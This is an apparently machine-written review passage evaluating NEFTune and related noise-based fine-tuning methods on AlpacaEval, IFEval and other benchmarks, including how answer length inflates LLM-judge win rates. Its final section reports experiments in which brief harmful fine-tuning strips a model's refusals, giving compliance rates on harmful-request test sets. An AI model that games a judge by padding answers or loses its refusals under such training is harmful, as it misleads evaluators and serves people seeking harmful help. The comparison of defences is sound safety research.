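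Model size probably doesn't explain the poor result at 30B, since the 70B model gained almost 14 points with full fine-tuning. The QLoRA runs lasted one epoch instead of three, so the models had less time to overfit and there was less overfitting for noise to prevent. Jain and colleagues suggest that the number of epochs or the low precision may be responsible, but they didn't test either explanation.

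They also chose α using AlpacaEval. They trained models with α set to 5, 10 and 15 and reported the one that ChatGPT scored highest, while ordinary SFT had only one run. This gives NEFTune a small unfair advantage, but it can't explain the main result, because on Alpaca the three settings scored 62.55%, 61.18% and 61.86%, all far above the 48.26% of ordinary SFT.

### How much of the gain is length?

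Judges tend to prefer long answers, and NEFTune made answers longer on all four datasets. They became 2.8 times as long on Alpaca and 1.5 to 1.6 times as long on the others. The larger the increase on a dataset, the larger the gain in win rate. We'd expect this pattern if length caused the gains, but four datasets are too few to prove that it did.

Alpaca's responses average 270 characters, so ordinary SFT on them trains a model to give short answers. Noise seems to counteract this, but so can different data. Ordinary SFT on OpenPlatypus produced answers of 1,101 characters and a win rate of 62.00%, close to the 1,062 characters and 64.69% that NEFTune produced on Alpaca. Ordinary SFT on Evol-Instruct had a higher win rate than both, with shorter answers. A developer with better data might have much less to gain from noise.

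Jain and colleagues addressed the objection about length by trying to make a model trained without noise write longer answers. They used Llama-1-7B trained on Alpaca, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Average length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 375 | 32.36% |
| Prompt asks for a comprehensive response | 495 | 42.14% |
| Prompt asks for a long response | 614 | 44.84% |
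| Prompt asks for a long and comprehensive response | 621 | 48.01% |
| Model can't stop before 250 tokens | 1,111 | 38.58% |
| NEFTune | 1,058 | 61.99% |

Preventing the model from stopping produced answers as long as NEFTune's, but the win rate was 23 points lower, so length alone does not explain NEFTune's win rate. However, this is a weak control, because the model has to keep writing after it has finished its answer, and what it adds may be repetitive or irrelevant. It tests whether the judge rewards padding, but not whether the judge rewards answers planned to be longer from the start.

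The prompts are a fairer comparison, but the answers they produced were still much shorter than NEFTune's. Even so, asking for a long and comprehensive response achieved more than half of NEFTune's gain without changing the training. The remaining 14 points could come from better content, NEFTune's extra 437 characters, or both.

Other runs suggest that longer answers stop raising the win rate at some point. On Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, uniform noise with α = 15 produced answers of 820 characters and a win rate of 61.86%. Gaussian noise produced answers of 1,371 characters but a slightly lower win rate of 60.93%.

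One published example shows what the extra text can contain. Asked to explain the basics of quantum computing, the model trained without noise wrote three sentences that mentioned superposition and entanglement without explaining them. The NEFTune model wrote seven sentences, which explained superposition and listed possible applications. Most readers would find the second answer more useful. But it also wrongly claimed that entanglement allows people to send large amounts of data quickly. Entanglement can't transmit data by itself. A judge that rewards detail and is weak on facts could miss such an error.

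Jain and colleagues also compared 140 pairs of answers themselves, without being told which model had written each answer. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 pairs and the other model's in 30, and called 22 a draw. NEFTune therefore won 74.6% of the comparisons that weren't draws. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, NEFTune won 92.8%.

The human evaluation supports a real improvement, but it also suggests that GPT-4's evaluation overstated it. The researchers were judging their own method, and the difference in length may often have revealed which answers came from it. People can also favour longer answers, so this study doesn't separate length from quality either.

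The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval would be a better test, and researchers could apply it to the original answers without training any new models.

### A comparison on seven datasets

Shi and colleagues found much smaller gains when they used NEFTune as a baseline. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets with and without noise. Three of the datasets, labelled LESS in the table, each contain 13,533 examples that an automatic method selected to help with a particular benchmark.

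| Training data | AlpacaEval 1.0, ordinary SFT | AlpacaEval 1.0, NEFTune | Change on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Change on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca selection (5,305 examples) | 16.29% | 21.37% | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Dolly selection (2,996 examples) | 13.42% | 14.04% | +0.03 | +0.19 |
| Dolly selection (9,229 examples) | 21.54% | 31.61% | +0.56 | −0.12 |
| LESS, for multilingual questions | 5.12% | 8.35% | +0.70 | +0.11 |
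| LESS, for knowledge | 4.42% | 6.22% | −0.14 | +0.20 |
| LESS, for reasoning | 36.20% | 39.81% | +0.51 | +0.27 |
| LIMA | 33.06% | 30.51% | −0.15 | +0.02 |

Scores on AlpacaEval 1.0 rose on six of the seven datasets, by an average of 3.1 points if LIMA is included. The average gain was 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, or about two more wins in 805 comparisons, and 0.08 points out of 10 on MT-Bench.

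The two versions of AlpacaEval may give different results because they use different opponents. A longer answer may be enough to beat the older model in version 1.0, but not GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, which also writes detailed answers. Models this weak also rarely win on version 2.0, so a real improvement could fail to show up there. MT-Bench, which has no opponent, also showed little improvement. The gain from noise therefore seems to depend heavily on how the test compares answers.

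On Alpaca, noise improved the score by 5 points with 5,305 selected examples and by 35 points when Jain and colleagues used all 52,002. This is surprising because small datasets are easier to overfit, so we might expect noise to help them more. The selection of examples and the training settings also differed, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

LIMA is the exception on AlpacaEval 1.0, where its score dropped by 2.55 points with noise. Its responses are long, so ordinary SFT on it doesn't teach a model to be brief, and noise has no such habit to weaken. The drop could be chance, as the sampling error on each score is about 1.7 points. However, when Shi and colleagues added noise to their own method, which includes the instructions in the loss, the score on LIMA also fell, from 32.94% to 30.77%, while scores on the other six datasets rose by 2.7 to 13.3 points.

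Noise did little harm to other abilities. The average score on the 18 conventional benchmarks changed by less than 0.8 points on each of the seven datasets, and rose on five of them. Scores on the four multiple-choice tests in the original NEFTune paper also stayed about the same.

### Noise and checkable instructions

A better score from a judge doesn't guarantee a better score on IFEval, or the reverse. Chatterjee and colleagues trained models to predict only the prompts in a dataset, not the responses. With a large and varied dataset, this improved scores on every test they used, including IFEval, except AlpacaEval, which uses a judge.

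Longer answers could also hurt a model on some IFEval prompts and help it on others. A 170-word answer, the average for NEFTune on Alpaca, exceeds a 60-word limit but meets a 100-word minimum. The overall effect depends on whether the model adjusts the length of its answers when a prompt asks it to, and we can't tell that from average lengths.

Khadangi and colleagues report IFEval scores for NoiseFiT, their method of adding noise to a model's inner layers. They trained five models on 832 simple questions with short answers, written by Grok 3, and varied how strong the noise was and which layers received it. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

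| Model | IFEval without noise | IFEval with noise | Noisy runs that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.69 | 6.47 to 7.95 | 0 of 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.98 | 8.87 to 10.91 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.16 | 12.20 to 14.60 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37.52 | 29.21 to 39.37 | 2 of 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.46 | 10.17 to 14.42 | 17 of 20 |

Noise lowered the score in 13 of 16 runs on the four smaller models but raised it in 17 of 20 runs on Mistral-7B. Model size could explain the difference, but Mistral-7B was the only model with 7 billion parameters, so the cause could also be something else particular to Mistral.

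Most of these changes are small. Mistral's best run passed 78 of IFEval's 541 prompts, while the baseline passed 62. The sampling error on a score near 12% is about 1.4 points. The 17 successful runs share a single baseline, so if the baseline run happened to score badly, they would all look better than they should. Khadangi and colleagues highlight Mistral's best result, but its 20 noisy runs averaged 12.7%, a gain of only 1.2 points.

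Noise damaged Gemma most clearly. Its score fell from 37.52 to 29.21, or 45 fewer prompts, when the researchers added noise with a base strength of 0.1 to the three layers where noise changed the activations least in relative terms. With a base strength of 0.01 in layers chosen the same way, the score rose to 39.37, so lighter noise may be harmless where stronger noise isn't. But on Llama-3.2-3B, the only run that beat the baseline used the stronger noise.

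The choice of layers had no consistent effect either. With three noisy layers and a noise strength of 0.01, all four smaller models scored higher with noise in the most stable layers than in the least stable ones. But Mistral scored higher with noise in the least stable layers (13.68) than in the most stable ones (10.91).

These results are weak evidence about NEFTune, because NoiseFiT adds noise in different places and changes the loss, and either difference could have affected IFEval scores. Few of the training questions set word limits or required formats, which may be why most scores stayed low. A fairer test would be to train a current base model on a varied instruction dataset with and without NEFTune, using several random seeds, and report both IFEval and a length-controlled judge score.

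### Corrupting the text of instructions

Researchers can also add noise to the words of an instruction, rather than to the numbers that represent them. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) corrupted instructions in six ways: they removed common words such as "the", shuffled, deleted, replaced or inserted words, or added spelling mistakes. Each change except the removal of common words affected about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They left the example responses unchanged.

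They trained base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 123,000 examples. In different runs, they corrupted none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions. They then tested the models on knowledge, reasoning and maths questions, with and without similar corruption.

Corrupting every training instruction did almost no harm and sometimes helped. With clean test instructions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.6 on the knowledge test MMLU after training on corrupted instructions and 78.1 after training on clean ones. When all the test instructions were corrupted too, the scores were 72.8 and 71.4. On BIG-Bench Hard, the model trained on corrupted instructions scored 81.7 with clean test instructions and 70.8 with corrupted ones, compared with 81.8 and 70.1 for the model trained on clean instructions.

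The results for corrupted maths questions are hard to interpret. After training on clean instructions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 90.0 on the clean maths test, 15.3 when a quarter of the test instructions were corrupted, and 55.0 when all of them were. More corruption shouldn't make a test so much easier. The scoring seems to have counted correct answers only among the corrupted questions but divided by the total number of questions.

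In another experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled all the words in every training instruction. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard and 58.0 on maths, slightly above its scores after training on intact instructions (60.9 and 56.0). They suggest that the model can work out the task from the rest of the input.

If that is right, these tests are poor evidence about instruction-following. A maths question makes the task obvious even when the instruction above it is garbled, but an instruction such as "use no commas" can't be worked out from the rest of the prompt.

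Corrupted text could even teach a model to ignore instructions. One of the original instructions asks for a paragraph in a "shorter, easier to understand form". The program replaced some words and removed the request for a shorter version, but the response stayed the same, so the model would learn to shorten text without being asked. A single changed word can also matter at test time. Llama-3.1-70B, trained on corrupted instructions, chose the wrong answer when a question asked for the sentence with the "following" adjective order instead of the "correct" one.

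This risk is lower with NEFTune because its noise is too small to turn one word into another. Results from one kind of noise can't be assumed to hold for the other. Alajrami and colleagues also didn't use IFEval or AlpacaEval.

### Adding noise to the training of an instruct model

Most of these experiments test whether a base model can learn to follow instructions when trained with noise. There is less evidence on models that already follow instructions. When Jain and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on Evol-Instruct, its win rate with the AlpacaEval judge was 81.74% with NEFTune and 74.44% with ordinary SFT. But Evol-Instruct is instruction data, so this experiment doesn't test whether noise protects instruction-following while a model learns something unrelated.

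Nam and colleagues come closer to testing whether noise protects a model's existing abilities, though they measured maths instead of instruction-following. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 3,000 general instructions from Dolly lowered its average maths score from 60.5 to 56.6. With NEFTune, the score fell to 57.7, so the noise prevented a little over a quarter of the loss.

Their own method, Learning-from-the-Undesirable (LfU), kept the score at 60.3. At each training step, LfU adds a small set of extra weights to the model and adjusts them to make its answers worse. It then penalizes the difference between the model's activations with and without this change. Like NEFTune, LfU trains the model to withstand a disturbance, but it uses a harmful one instead of a random one.

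LfU scored higher than NEFTune on maths in all eight comparisons, which covered four models and two training sets. NEFTune beat ordinary SFT in all eight, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. However, a training step with LfU took about three times as long as one with ordinary SFT, or 1.7 times as long in a faster version of LfU. NEFTune adds almost no time.

Noise chosen to raise the loss doesn't always work better than random noise. FreeLB, an older method, searches for the embedding noise that raises the loss most, while NEFTune adds random noise. When Jain and colleagues trained Llama-1-7B on Evol-Instruct and used ChatGPT as the judge, NEFTune had a win rate of 67.45%, compared with 63.48% for FreeLB and 62.30% for ordinary SFT.

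### Refusals and safety

Jain and colleagues didn't rigorously test NEFTune's effect on safety, and they warn that further training of Llama-2-7B-Chat may have weakened its ability to avoid toxic output. A model that is better at following instructions could also be better at following harmful ones, so a higher AlpacaEval score isn't evidence that the model is safe.

Shi and colleagues report an average score across three tests that cover truthfulness, toxic language and ethical judgement. With NEFTune, this average fell on five of their seven datasets, by 2.28 and 3.88 points on two of them and by 0.15 points or less on the other three. It rose by 0.66 points on one dataset and by 9.26 points on the LESS set for reasoning.

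The rise of 9.26 points probably comes more from an unusual baseline run than from noise. After ordinary SFT on that dataset, five of the model's six category scores, including safety, were within 0.15 points of the untuned base model's. On the other two LESS datasets, ordinary SFT changed several of these scores by 5 points or more. Without the unusual run, the average effect of noise on safety is slightly negative.

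None of these three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, but Nam and colleagues measured this in the refusal experiment described earlier. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model complied with on three test sets, before and after the five steps of harmful training.

| Test set | Ordinary SFT | NEFTune | Loss on instructions too | LfU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 2.7%, then 34.8% | 2.4%, then 29.1% | 5.8%, then 60.9% | 2.4%, then 5.8% |
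| PureBad | 3.0%, then 55.0% | 3.0%, then 37.0% | 8.0%, then 80.0% | 4.0%, then 10.0% |
| AdvBench | 0.2%, then 7.3% | 0.0%, then 4.8% | 1.2%, then 81.9% | 0.0%, then 0.6% |

Noise didn't stop the model from learning to refuse, and it helped protect the refusals on all three test sets, though LfU protected them far better. Including the instructions in the loss weakened the refusals. Shi and colleagues got some of their best AlpacaEval scores by combining that method with NEFTune, but the combination may not be as safe as NEFTune alone.

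The experiment doesn't test whether the model still helps with harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% on every test set and be useless at following instructions. The noise was also present while the model learned to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether existing refusals survive when a developer uses NEFTune to fine-tune a finished instruct model. Checking that would require testing both harmful and harmless requests before and after the training.
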